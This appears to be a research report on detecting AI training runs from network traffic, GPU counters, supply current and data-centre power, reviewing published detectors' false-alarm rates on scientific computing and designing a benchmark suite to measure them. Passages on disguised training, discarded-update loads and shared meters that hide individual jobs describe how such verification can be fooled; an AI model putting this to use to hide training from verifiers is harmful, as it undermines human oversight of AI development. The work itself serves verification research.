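**Seismic inversion and data-parallel training.** Like training, full-waveform inversion sums gradients across chips before each update. A map of 512 × 512 × 512 wave speeds in 32-bit numbers takes up 537 MB, so the all-reduce that sums its gradients moves 1.07 GB per chip. Training a network with 268 million weights and 16-bit gradients would produce the same volume, so an observer could not distinguish the two jobs by the type of operation or its size.

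Timing might distinguish a seismic inversion from training, since an inversion's updates probably come further apart. If each shot is spread over several chips, those chips will also swap boundary data (halo exchanges) between the gradient sums. Both differences depend on the survey and the program, and an inversion with a small map and short recordings would update more often.

Training a scientific network produces the same traffic pattern as training a language model because both are training, so a detector that flags the scientific network has at worst found a kind of training it was not meant to find. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) compares several language models with two image networks. Traffic differed between the two types and was similar within each. A scientific network built on the same transformer design as a language model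 would probably be harder to distinguish from one than an image classifier would be.

A network's size can be estimated from its traffic. In plain data parallelism with 16-bit gradients, each chip sends about four bytes per weight at each step, two in each half of the all-reduce. If each chip sends 280 GB per step, the network therefore has about 70 billion weights. If the 170-million-weight turbulence network in *PEST* were trained this way on many chips, each would send only 680 MB per step. The ratio is different if the gradients are 32-bit or each chip holds only part of the model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the volume and timing of the traffic depend on the model's architecture and on how developers split it. A verifier who knows how the model is split could distinguish a small scientific network from a large language model, but could not tell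 whether a large network was learning from genomes or from web pages.

### Tests of traffic-based detection

No published study appears to have tested a traffic-based training detector on simulations. Each of the closest studies omits simulations, training or measurements of traffic between nodes.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds training jobs in switch records so that a cloud company can diagnose slow ones without access to its customers' software. From one minute of records, it correctly grouped 2,880 GPUs into 19 jobs. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same job, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. This procedure finds training jobs because the company's platform hosts training. On a supercomputer, it would group the chips running a climate model just as well.

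To label each pair of communicating GPUs, the system then divides their transfers into steps at the long gaps and counts the different transfer sizes in a typical step. It labels the pair as part of a pipeline if there is only one size, and as data-parallel otherwise. A correction then relabels pairs that are linked through other data-parallel pairs. The labels were 100% correct on five training jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. The rule would label a halo exchange as a pipeline if each neighbour receives one message of fixed size per step. It would label a multigrid solver as data-parallel because the solver's messages shrink on the coarser grids. Jiang and colleagues rely on fixed partners and regular steps, which are common to training and many simulations.

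Older evidence suggests that traffic can identify scientific programs. In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (2012), Whalen, Peisert and Bishop wanted to detect misuse of supercomputers, such as password cracking. They trained classifiers on 1,681 communication logs from 29 scientific codes, using the name, size, partners and repeat count of each call. The best classifiers reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 88%. The score applies to single calls, so a decision based on a whole job might be more accurate.

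Most errors were between codes that use the same kind of mathematics or the same library. PARATEC, a spectral code for materials, was the hardest to recognise, with a recall of 63%. Whalen and colleagues also show that the traffic pattern of the molecular dynamics code NAMD changes with the arrangement of molecules. None of the 29 codes trained a neural network. The logs also included operation names, which a switch does not record.

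Rahman and Tajdari tested a training detector on scientific programs, in 65 runs that included Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies. But every run stayed on one machine with at most eight GPUs, and the only traffic counters were for PCIe, the GPU's connection to the host computer. They write that their classifier learned to recognise the all-gathers and reduce-scatters that training performs over NVLink, but none of its nine counters measures NVLink. It could therefore have detected these operations only through their effects on other readings, such as power and utilisation.

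## Error rates that published detectors report on non-training work

Four papers from 2026 report how often a training detector flags work that is not training. None gives a separate false-positive rate for scientific computing, and none tested a simulation code that scientists use in production. Their results can still narrow the range of possible rates for science, and they show which kinds of work are likely to cause false alarms.

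### Detectors that read the chip's counters

The broadest test is the one by Rahman and Tajdari, who read nine counters once a second. They made 1,404 recordings, or runs, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 537 were not training:

| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Language-model inference | 264 |
| Other inference (images, speech) | 88 |
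| Scientific programs | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPUs | 34 |
| Miscellaneous | 14 |

Scientific programs, including Fourier transforms and n-body simulations (of many interacting bodies), account for 65 of the non-training runs, or 12%. It is unclear how many different programs there were. Rahman and Tajdari count 19 distinct non-AI workloads in the text and 16 in a table, but their stated total of 162 workloads, with 93 training and 40 inference, leaves 29. With any of these counts, the 65 scientific runs must come from a handful of programs run repeatedly on different GPUs.

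Rahman and Tajdari's classifier cuts each recording into 30-second windows and computes 166 numbers from each, such as the average power, its spread and how regularly it repeats. A random forest then classifies each window by whether it contains training, combining the results of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes/no tests to the numbers. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted the forest to four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The accuracy was 98.21%, the recall 98.90% and the false-positive rate 3.06%. Accuracy is measured per window, and the false-positive rate appears to be as well, although the sentence that reports it mentions held-out runs.

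An average of 3.06% is consistent with a wide range of rates for science. If every run contributed about the same number of windows, the classifier could have flagged no scientific windows, or a quarter of them and nothing else, since 25% of 12% is about 3%.

Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from one run in the same group, but other runs of the same program could be in the data used for fitting. The 3.06% therefore mostly measures how the classifier handles new runs of programs in that data, whereas most codes at a supercomputing centre would not be in it. They also ran a harder test with ordinary, undisguised work, leaving one program out of the fitting data at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted program was 97.6%, which is still high but could include complete failures on some programs. With about 90 ordinary programs, two that the classifier always got wrong would account for nearly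 all of the 2.4% error.

New hardware seems to be less of a problem. The classifier was fitted to eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, with each model left out in turn, and it was 100% accurate for eight of the nine. But the GPUs used for fitting had run many of the same programs as the one used for testing, so this result does not extend to new programs.

The version that Rahman and Tajdari would deploy has two stages. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second separates training from inference. They explain that the first stage depends heavily on levels, such as how much memory the job occupies and how much power it draws. A short Fourier-transform test may differ from AI work in these respects, but a production simulation that fills the memory and keeps the chip busy for days may not. If the first stage misclassifies a simulation as AI, the second must label it training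 or inference, because it was fitted only to those two kinds of work. The second stage uses rhythm and regularity instead of levels. A steady simulation could well resemble training more than it resembles a chatbot answering requests, though Rahman and Tajdari did not report which of their false positives arose this way.

In the MIT Supercloud challenge of 2022, every labelled job trains a neural network, and the task is to identify which of 26 networks it is. The challenge has been cited as earlier evidence that a classifier can distinguish machine learning from other computing, but it can't show this because it has no labelled jobs of other kinds. Tang and colleagues recorded seven readings about nine times a second on V100 GPUs and summarised each minute in 28 numbers that describe how the readings vary together. A random forest reached 93% accuracy, slightly better than the neural networks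 they tried. Its errors were not false alarms, because it only confused one network with another, such as two image classifiers. It would have to label a climate model as one of the 26 networks, so it would classify all scientific computing as training. Tang and colleagues planned to add other supercomputing workloads to the labelled data.

### Detectors that measure a GPU's current

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings with a current probe on one H200. Of these, 510 were training, 170 were inference and 250 were not AI. Their detector is a two-stage random forest with 30 features, mostly the share of the signal in different frequency bands. It does not use the absolute level of the current. When tested on AI models it had not seen before, it assigned 97% of recordings to the correct class, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

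The paper does not give a separate false-positive rate for the 250 non-AI recordings, but the detector's overall accuracy sets an upper limit. The detector got about 32 recordings wrong. Even if all of these were non-AI recordings mistaken for training, the rate would be 13%. The actual rate is probably much lower, since some errors must have involved inference or missed training.

The 250 recordings cover an idle GPU and 24 single operations, each repeated in a loop. Some operations are common in scientific programs, including two kinds of Fourier transform and the multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector. Others, such as convolution and layer normalisation, are building blocks of neural networks. The list includes matrix multiplication in 16-bit and 8-bit formats but none labelled FP64, and it contains no complete simulation program.

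Single operations are probably easier to distinguish from training than whole programs. A single operation repeated in a loop has no phase change like the one that causes the optimizer dip in training. A materials code like Abinit does change phase, because it alternates between large matrix products and steps limited by memory speed. It is unknown whether its dips resemble those of an optimizer.

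Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule that looks for the dip directly. It changes the forest's label from inference to training when the current falls far enough below its typical level for about 20 milliseconds and the signal during the dip is mostly at low frequencies. The required drop is between a third and a half, depending on the version of the detector. They chose this threshold so that the rule would not flag any additional non-AI or inference recordings in their main collection. Because of this tuning, the absence of extra false alarms there can't be used to predict the rate on a new program.

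*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* partially checks these results. A similar analysis of the same recordings, reduced to 200,000 samples a second, reached 91% accuracy instead of 97%. Slower sampling does not seem to explain the whole difference, because Gargiulo and Kulp found 95 to 96% at nearby sampling rates. The two analyses also used different features and filters.

The same paper describes new recordings that last for hours, which made it possible to count alarms as a monitor would raise them. An alarm started when three of five successive windows were flagged. A classifier fitted to labelled examples raised no alarm in 0.95 hours of non-AI work, which consisted of matrix multiplication, memory-heavy operations and artificial periodic loads. That recording is so short that the true rate could be as high as about three alarms an hour. The labelled examples also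 included the same broad kinds of non-AI work. The classifier raised three alarms in just under half an hour of ordinary inference, with a language model generating text.

The false alarm rate can be much higher on unfamiliar work. The paper also reports a test of two forests built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, one fitted only to ordinary work and the other also fitted to disguised training. The test recording came from a small language model processing prompts, which is inference. The first forest flagged 2.4% of the windows and the second flagged all of them. The fitting data for both included this kind of inference, but only from models with at least 4 billion weights, while the test model had 168 million. Adding disguised training to a detector's fitting data can therefore make it flag non-training work that it previously classified well, and the same could happen with a simulation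 code absent from the fitting data.

In the paper's main proposal, the operator declares what a GPU will run, the verifier records examples of it, and a "signature check" flags anything that looks different, without classifying it as training. This check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during the non-AI work. The alarms were correct under the check's own rule, because nobody had declared that work, but they show only that the work was undeclared. Training and non-AI work received similar scores, so a higher score does not make training more likely.

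On a supercomputer, the signature check would require a recording of every code that users are allowed to run. The check flagged all prompt reading when the recordings left it out, even though it was declared work on the same model. Recordings also have to cover several days. In a small trial, a check using examples from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Scientific codes might need even more examples, because some, such as the lattice QCD code MILC, change their power pattern with problem size. The paper did not test how the effort grows as the list of declared work gets longer.

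### Detection from a facility's power supply

Kimpson and colleagues look for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole data centre. All of the traces in their detection tests come from a mathematical model, with no recordings from a real facility. Their detector has to cope with a rhythm that drifts, since a slow chip or a congested network can change the step time during a run. It works as follows:

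1. Cut a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compare each with the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the chosen frequencies are as strong as possible but change little from one frame to the next.

The score of the best path is

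V = (1/N) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}|],

where N is the number of frames and k_j is the number of the frequency chosen in frame j. L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median. The second sum is a penalty of one point for each step up or down in frequency. A regular cycle that drifts slowly gets a high score, because the path can follow it at little cost. Irregular fluctuations get a low score, because their strongest frequency jumps around.

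Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of traces exceeded it when the data centre's main load was inference. At this setting, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs that no one tried to hide. They therefore chose the 1% false-positive rate in advance, and it applies only to inference as they modelled it, with no steady rhythm.

They then tested what happens when other work does have one. For this they used three decision rules instead of the tracker alone. One adds up seven measures of how training-like a trace is, including the tracker's score. Another is a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each of eight such measures. The third is a random forest that uses the shape of the power trace. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. Kimpson and colleagues set each to a 1% false-positive rate on inference and applied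 it to 200 five-minute traces of each of five loads that are not training:

| Load | How they built it | Traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps whose updates are discarded | The training model, unchanged | 100% |
| Gradients without an optimizer update | The training model with a drop of about 5% per cycle instead of 30% | 97–100% |
| A loop of non-AI operations | The training model with each change in power spread over half a second | 100% |
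| A power controller that switches back and forth | A square wave with 0.4 cycles per second | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular bursts | The inference model, with power raised and lowered by half 0.9 times a second | 100% |

The same rule can therefore have a false-positive rate of 1% on one kind of non-training work and nearly 100% on another. A facility that expected the 1% rate on its own simulations could greatly underestimate its false alarms.

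However, these results do not show how often real simulations would be flagged. The loop of non-AI operations is the closest of the five to a simulation, but it is not based on a scientific program. Kimpson and colleagues made it by smoothing their model of training, so it has that model's training-like pace, its drop of about 30% in every cycle, and its step times, which vary by only about 10%. A detector of training can be expected to flag a load with these properties, but how many scientific codes have them is an open question.

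The ocean part of the climate model ICON and the benchmark HPL-MxP can step at rates within the detector's range, while ICON's atmosphere can step well above it. Many grid codes pause only briefly to exchange data between chips, perhaps for a few milliseconds, which is unlikely to lower a whole machine's power by 30%. A molecular simulation with a neural force field is structured like the load that computes gradients without an update, but it would risk a false alarm only if it took about one step per second.

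The test loads also ran alone. On a supercomputer, one meter usually measures the combined power of many jobs, which makes changes in any single job harder to detect. If 20 unrelated jobs draw equal power, a 30% drop in one of them lowers the total by only 1.5%. This should reduce false alarms from individual simulations, but it would hide individual training runs just as well. In Kimpson and colleagues' main tests, a single job accounted for 90% of the computing load.

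One source of false alarms has been measured on real hardware. An A100's own power management caused a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied over time, but not when the load was constant or the card was idle, so an uneven simulation might also trigger it. The fluctuation should matter less on a large machine, because the controllers on separate cards are not synchronised. Their combined fluctuation should grow with the square root of the number of cards, whereas the rhythm of a synchronised training run grows in proportion to the number of cards. With 10,000 cards, the fluctuation would be 100 times as large as on one card, and the training rhythm 10,000 times as large.

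### Why better analysis cannot separate identical traces

Kimpson and colleagues argue that some false alarms are unavoidable whatever method the verifier uses. A detector's decision depends only on the trace it receives. Suppose that a training job A and a simulation B produce traces with the same distribution, meaning that every possible trace is as likely to come from one as from the other. Then, for any detector,

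Pr(flag | A) = Pr(flag | B).

The left side is the recall for jobs like A, and the right side is the false-positive rate for jobs like B. A detector that catches 95% of training jobs like A must therefore flag 95% of simulations like B. Fitting the detector to more examples or using a cleverer algorithm does not change this.

A load that runs complete training steps and discards each update draws the same power as training because it does the same work. A faster meter would not help tell the two apart, because the job performs the optimizer update before discarding the result.

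Few scientific jobs will match training exactly, but a similar limit applies to partial overlap. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of traces. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no traces in common. For any detector,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ d.

With d = 0.2, for example, a detector with 95% recall has a false-positive rate of at least 75%. If d is close to 1, the limit hardly matters.

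The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute its premise that the traces are alike. Whether they are depends on the sensor and on how long the verifier watches. A simulation that matches training on a facility meter may lack the optimizer dip that a fast probe on one GPU would detect. HPL-MxP may keep a training-like pace for five minutes, but over an hour its steps become noticeably faster. Network traffic may distinguish two jobs that draw the same power. For most scientific work, a verifier who gets too many false alarms from one instrument could therefore reduce them by using another or recording for longer. Nobody appears to have estimated d for a real simulation and a real training run with any of these sensors.

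### Named scientific codes

Researchers have tested classifiers on named scientific codes, but for purposes other than detecting AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites three studies, from 2020 to 2024, on recognising supercomputer workloads by their power use. All three assume that the operator is not trying to hide anything. Recognising a known code is also easier than deciding whether an unknown one is training.

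The closest recent work is Minos, a system from Jain and colleagues that groups programs. It does not detect training, but its groups allow a rough count of the false alarms a verifier would raise if it flagged every program grouped with a training job. The paper's summary table, which differs in places from its clustering results, lists training jobs only in the mixed power group. Of the four scientific codes with a power group, the verifier would therefore flag LSMS and the smaller of two LULESH problems, but not LAMMPS or MILC. If programs were grouped by their use of the arithmetic units and memory instead, the verifier would flag at least three of five codes (LULESH, LSMS and MILC). The other two, LAMMPS and the turbulence code M-PSDNS, fell into the compute-intensive group, which contains no job that the paper clearly identifies as training.

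This detector is crude, and a good one should do better. It groups power readings without using their order, which the other studies rely on. But it uses real scientific codes, and most of the published error rates are not based on them.

The table lists what each study measured. "Scale" is the largest system behind a single test.

| Study | Sensor | Scientific workloads tested | Reported rate and what it is a rate of | Scale |
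|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, once a second | 65 runs, including Fourier transforms and n-body simulations | 3.06% false positives, apparently among 30-second windows of all non-training work | 8 GPUs in one machine |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million samples a second | Single operations only | 97% accuracy among five-second recordings in three classes | 1 GPU |
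| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe, 200,000 samples a second | Single operations and artificial periodic loads | Classifier: no alarms in 0.95 hours of non-AI work. Signature check: in alarm 99.8% of that time | 1 GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter, 20 readings a second | One synthetic loop of non-AI operations | 100% of five-minute traces flagged, at a setting that flags 1% of inference | No hardware |
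| Tang and colleagues | Seven GPU readings, nine times a second | None | 93% accuracy in naming the network, among one-minute samples | Jobs on several nodes, scored one GPU at a time |
| Jain and colleagues | Power every 1–2 milliseconds; utilisation counters | LAMMPS, LULESH, LSMS, MILC, M-PSDNS | None, as the system only groups programs | Nodes with up to 8 GPUs |

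## Building a benchmark suite that measures false alarms

No published test gives a false-positive rate for scientific computing, so a regulator or computing centre that needs one will have to commission a test. The first decision is how many different programs to include, because that number determines most of the test's cost and how low a rate it can demonstrate.

### How many programs the suite needs

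Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of all scientific programs, and a tester picks n of them at random. The chance that it flags none of the n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 programs with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 470 programs, and two raise it to about 630. A suite of 25 programs with no false alarms only shows that the rate is below about 11%.

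Gargiulo and Kulp's collection has 25 kinds of non-AI work, each recorded ten times. A detector will usually classify all ten recordings of the same loop on the same GPU the same way, so they amount to little more than one test. If a detector flagged none of the 250 recordings, counting each as a separate test would give an upper bound of 1.2% on its false alarm rate, but the 11% bound from counting each kind of work once is closer to the truth.

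Cutting recordings into windows makes the mistake larger. If each program supplies m windows and the detector's errors on windows from one program have a correlation of ρ, then N windows are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. Take 25 programs with 400 windows each, 10,000 in all. With ρ = 1, the detector gets either all or none of a program's windows right, and the 10,000 windows are worth 25 tests. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 50, and even with ρ = 0.1 only about 240. A tester who sees no errors can't estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to count programs.

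Three hundred programs is more than the existing benchmarks offer. *An HPC Benchmark Survey and Taxonomy for Characterization* (Herten, Pearce and Guimarães, 2025) lists just over 180, and many of those are small synthetic tests or run only on conventional processors. Even if all of them ran on GPUs and none caused a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be about 1.7%. A commissioner who wants to demonstrate a bound of 1% will have to collect programs from scientists as well. A more realistic first target is 5%, which takes about 60 programs.

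### Step 1: choose the workloads

The suite should have two parts, with results reported separately. One part represents ordinary use, so the tester draws its programs at random from a centre's job records, with heavily used programs more likely to be chosen. The 3/n bound assumes a random draw, so it applies only to this part.

The other part contains programs chosen because they resemble training, such as HPL-MxP, materials codes with emulated FP64, simulations with neural force fields, spectral codes and seismic inversion. The detector's false alarm rate on these programs would overstate the rate at a typical centre, but the results show which kinds of science it is likely to mistake for training.

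Existing suites save a lot of work because they come with inputs, instructions and checks that the program ran correctly. Supercomputing centres wrote many of them to compare bids for new machines. *Application-Driven Exascale* (Herten, Achilles and colleagues, 2024) describes the JUPITER suite, whose designers chose programs by analysing how the centre had allocated computing time on earlier machines. *Updating the SPP Benchmark Suite for Extreme-Scale Systems* describes an older selection based on three and a half years of jobs on Blue Waters, a US supercomputer. The Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier (OLCF) designed its OLCF-6 suite to reflect the kinds of science and programming it expects to take up most of its next machine's time.

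| Suite | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL-2 | 23 tests, including molecular dynamics, particle transport and a climate model | Written for the purchase of Frontier and El Capitan, which are now running |
| OLCF-6 | Four simulation codes (LAMMPS, M-PSDNS, MILC, QMCPACK) and two programs that train networks | Last changed in July 2024 |
| JUPITER suite | 16 applications, three of which train networks, and 7 synthetic tests | Open source since 2024 |
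| SPEChpc 2021 | Science and engineering codes in four sizes, from one node to hundreds | Updated in October 2025; requires a licence |
| MLPerf HPC | Training of scientific networks | Discontinued as a separate competition; code still available |
| HPL-MxP | Dense linear algebra in short number formats | Still in use for rankings in 2026 |

MLPerf HPC cannot measure false alarms because every workload in it is training, so flags on them are unintended catches rather than false alarms. According to insideHPC's *MLPerf Releases Results for HPC v1.0 ML Training Benchmark* (2021), its networks perform tasks such as detecting hurricanes in climate data and predicting the forces between atoms. The suite is also no longer current. MLCommons' *October 21, 2024 HPC Working Group Meeting* (2024) records that the consortium behind it cancelled version 4.0 for lack of submissions and planned to hand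 the benchmarks to its science group. MLCommons' notes on the merger (2025) still list the code repositories.

The two training programs in OLCF-6 also need a positive label. One, FORGE, trains language models on scientific papers, and the other trains a network to plan neutron-scattering experiments. The JUPITER suite includes a program that trains a language model with 175 billion weights. A tester who labelled everything in a supercomputing suite as science would count correct detections of these programs as false alarms.

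The other suites vary in how well they are maintained. SPEC describes its latest release of SPEChpc as mainly bug fixes. The CORAL-2 codes remain useful, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs El Capitan, now has newer benchmarks for a system called ATS-6. Herten, Pearce and Guimarães found that three other well-known collections (Rodinia, the Unified European Applications Benchmark Suite and HPC Challenge) appear to be unmaintained.

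None of the six suites in the table covers seismic inversion or weather data assimilation, so the commissioner would have to add them. For neural force fields, the survey lists a benchmark called MLMD, part of a suite that Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote for its next machine.

### Step 2: vary the size, number format, node count and chip

MILC moved from one power group to another when its grid grew, so testing a single configuration of each program is not enough. Some suites already include different problem sizes. Herten, Achilles and colleagues prepared up to four versions of each of the five JUPITER applications that can run across the whole machine, filling 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the GPU's memory. They also warn that a problem sized for several nodes may fit on one node of a newer machine, which can severely change the program's behaviour. A tester who moves to a newer chip should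 therefore enlarge the problem.

The tester should run programs that multiply large matrices twice, once with native FP64 and once with emulated FP64. The tester also needs to record the library and its settings, because a benchmark's name does not show which method it uses. OLCF's rules, for example, allow a bidder to substitute a supported library without changing the program's own code.

Changing the number of nodes alters the balance between computing and communication. The OLCF notes that communication increasingly limits MILC as it runs on more nodes. Many benchmarks can't show this effect because they use only one node. In the 2025 survey, 88 entries were for a single node and 52 for several. Single-node tests are also of little use for evaluating detectors that rely on thousands of chips working in step.

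Finally, the tester should use chips from several generations and, if the rule will cover more than one maker, from different makers. Jain and colleagues did not compare utilisation between AMD and NVIDIA chips directly because the companies' tools measure it differently. A detector that reads utilisation counters therefore needs to be fitted and tested separately for each maker.

Testing every combination of three sizes, two formats, three node counts and three chips would take 54 runs per program. Starting from one typical configuration and changing one setting at a time takes eight. For 300 programs, that is 2,400 runs. If each used 32 GPUs for an hour, the total would be about 77,000 GPU-hours, less than 3% of what DeepSeek-V3's training took. This design can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together, so a few programs should also run with extreme combinations of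 settings, such as a small grid on many nodes.

The eight runs still count as one program. The tester should decide in advance which configuration represents normal use and base the main error rate on it. The other seven runs show how easily a change of settings would turn a correct result into a false alarm.

### Step 3: record whole jobs with all the sensors

Benchmark designers often leave out the parts of a job that don't help them measure speed. In JUPITER's lattice QCD test, they disabled checkpointing and left the first update out of the timing. Jain and colleagues cut the idle periods from the start and end of their power recordings, and measured utilisation only in each program's main loops. These choices made sense for their purposes, but a training detector would monitor the whole job. Loading data, saving a checkpoint and waiting all change the power draw, and regular checkpoints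 might add a periodic pattern to it.

The tester should turn checkpointing back on, at the interval that scientists normally use, and record from before the program starts until after it ends. The tester can get the times of each phase from the program's log. If a detector raises false alarms only during start-up, for instance, its designers could set it to ignore the first few minutes.

Benchmark runs may also be too short, because a recording has to last at least as long as the detector needs to reach a decision. The JUPITER suite's simulation of nerve cells takes 498 seconds on its usual eight nodes, long enough for only one complete five-minute window. HPL-MxP may look like training for five minutes but not for an hour. Running more time steps usually lengthens a simulation without changing its behaviour.

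Chip counters, power meters and network records should cover the same run and use the same clock. The tester can then check whether a job flagged using one instrument would be cleared using another, which separate recordings cannot show. Rahman and Tajdari did something similar on a small scale by comparing a desktop GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug. The paired readings were typically 78 milliseconds apart, close enough to follow a cycle of about one second.

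A facility meter measures many jobs at once, so each program should be tested both alone and as part of a realistic mix. The tester can create mixes easily by adding recorded power traces together, but should also record some from jobs running side by side, because shared networks and storage can change the jobs' timing.

### Step 4: split the data by application

Most detectors are fitted to labelled examples, so a fair test uses programs that were not among them. Suppose a tester cuts an hour-long LAMMPS run into 120 windows of 30 seconds, then randomly assigns 96 to fitting and 24 to testing. Nearly every test window will closely match one in the fitting data. The classifier can label it correctly by memorizing that jobs with this memory use and power level are not AI training, which will not help it with a different simulation. This problem, called leakage, can push the measured false-positive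 rate close to zero while leaving the rate for unfamiliar programs unknown.

Overlapping windows make leakage worse. Rahman and Tajdari start a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. To prevent this leakage, they kept all windows from the same run together when splitting the data, but they didn't keep all runs of the same program together.

Jobs that use several GPUs can leak in the same way. The 3,430 labelled jobs of Tang and colleagues produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings, about five per job, and recordings from the same job share a label. If a tester randomly assigned 80% of such recordings to fitting, a test recording from a five-GPU job would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one other recording from that job in the fitting data.

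To prevent leakage, the tester should put all data from one application on the same side of the split, including all versions, inputs, node counts and chips. Closely related programs may have to stay together too. For example, AMG2023 and Laghos both use the Hypre solver library, according to LLNL. A stricter split holds out a whole field, such as all lattice QCD codes. If the error rate rises sharply under the stricter split, the detector depends on having similar programs in its training data.

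The tester can rotate the groups so that each application is held out once, and all 300 programs then count towards the sample size. The tester also needs to split the training jobs this way, holding out whole networks, or the measured recall will be too high.

A commissioner who buys a finished detector can't control what its developers fitted it to. If the suite is public, they may have fitted the detector to it. The commissioner should therefore keep part of the suite secret until the test and replace programs once developers have seen them.

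### Step 5: fix the threshold, then report by field

A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can produce any false-positive rate. For example, setting the threshold just above the highest-scoring simulation gives a rate of zero.

Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for detecting the optimizer dip added no false alarms on the collection they had used to tune its threshold, but it did add some when they set the threshold on part of the collection and tested it on the rest.

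A sound test uses three separate groups of applications: one for fitting the detector, one for choosing the threshold and one for measuring the error rate. Before running the detector on the third group, the tester should record the threshold, the length of observation and the rule for combining results from individual windows into a decision about a job. The results should include recall at the same threshold, since a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms.

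The tester should then report the false alarm rate for each scientific field and identify the field with the highest rate. Suppose the suite has 30 programs from each of ten fields and the detector wrongly flags six. The overall rate is 2%, but if all six programs are from materials science, the rate is 20% in that field and zero in the others.

Rates for single fields are much less certain than the overall rate. If a field has 30 programs and no false alarms, the upper bound on its rate is still 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 5% for all ten fields would take about 600 programs in total. The worst field may also rank worst by chance. If the true rate were 5% in every field, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the ten had four or more false alarms among its 30 programs, a rate of 13% or higher. The tester should publish the counts along with the percentages and test the worst field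 again with new programs.

### Step 6: add jobs from a real machine

Scientists also write their own scripts, choose inefficient settings and submit jobs that crash. A benchmark suite covers such jobs poorly, but recordings from a working supercomputer can fill the gap. If a centre picks 300 jobs at random from a year's records and its detector wrongly flags none, the 1% bound holds for that centre's jobs. It holds even if 40 of the 300 ran LAMMPS, because the sample reflects how often the centre's users run it. The bound doesn't carry over to another centre with a different mix of jobs.

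Public archives are a useful starting point but cannot replace new recordings. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, published 1.6 million job records from Lisa, a Dutch national cluster, with several months of readings from its nodes. The readings were taken every 30 seconds, which is too infrequent to show a rhythm of one cycle per second.

The labels are a bigger problem. Chu and colleagues treat the jobs on GPU nodes as machine learning because more than 90% of them used libraries such as torch or cuda. But CUDA is NVIDIA's general system for programming GPUs, and many simulations use it too. The label also doesn't distinguish training from inference. To label jobs for a false-alarm test, the centre would have to inspect job scripts or ask users.

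Some jobs will remain unlabelled, and leaving them out could hide the difficult cases. The tester can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible false alarm rates. Suppose that of 1,000 sampled jobs, 40 are training, 900 are not and 60 are unknown, and that the detector flags 18 of the 900 and 12 of the 60. The rate is lowest if the 12 flagged unknown jobs were training and the other 48 were not, which gives 18 of 948, or 1.9%. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 30 of 912, or 3.3%.

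The tester must also decide how to weight the jobs. Half of the jobs on Lisa's conventional nodes finished within 24 seconds. If a GPU centre has many such short jobs, they will dominate a per-job false-alarm rate, although few detectors could flag them and no regulator would care if they did. The tester can avoid this by setting a minimum job length or weighting jobs by GPU-hours.

Detailed labels can compromise users' privacy, because a program's name and running times may reveal unpublished research. The public job records from Lisa give dates, sizes and outcomes. This protects users but prevents outsiders from sorting the jobs by field. A centre could run the finished detector itself and publish only the counts for each field, combining fields with very few projects. An auditor bound by confidentiality could then check a sample of the labels.

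Some programs can't leave their owners' machines. Weapons laboratories have classified codes, and even the JUPITER suite includes a closed-source program, DynQCD. Owners sometimes write a simplified public version, as the developers of the quantum-computer simulator JUQCS did for the JUPITER suite. Such a version may reproduce the main calculation but not the checkpoints or the power draw. The owner could run both versions under the same detector and report whether its decisions agree, without releasing the restricted code or its recordings.

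### Signs of a flattering result

A reader can often tell from the description of a test that its false-positive rate is too low to be realistic:

- **Single kernels only.** A kernel is one operation, such as a Fourier transform, that runs on the GPU. A looped kernel lacks the phase changes of a real simulation.
- **One machine.** The detector may have learned the quirks of one chip, cooling system or power supply. If the machine is a single node, the test also omits network traffic and synchronised power swings.
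- **Inference counted among the negatives.** Inference is not training, so it belongs in the test, but it needs its own rate. If a detector flags 1% of 900 inference jobs and 20% of 100 simulations, the combined rate is only 2.9%.
- **An average over easy jobs.** Adding 900 idle or very short jobs to 100 demanding simulations can turn a rate of 20% into 2%.

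## Which scientific runs are large enough to cross a compute threshold

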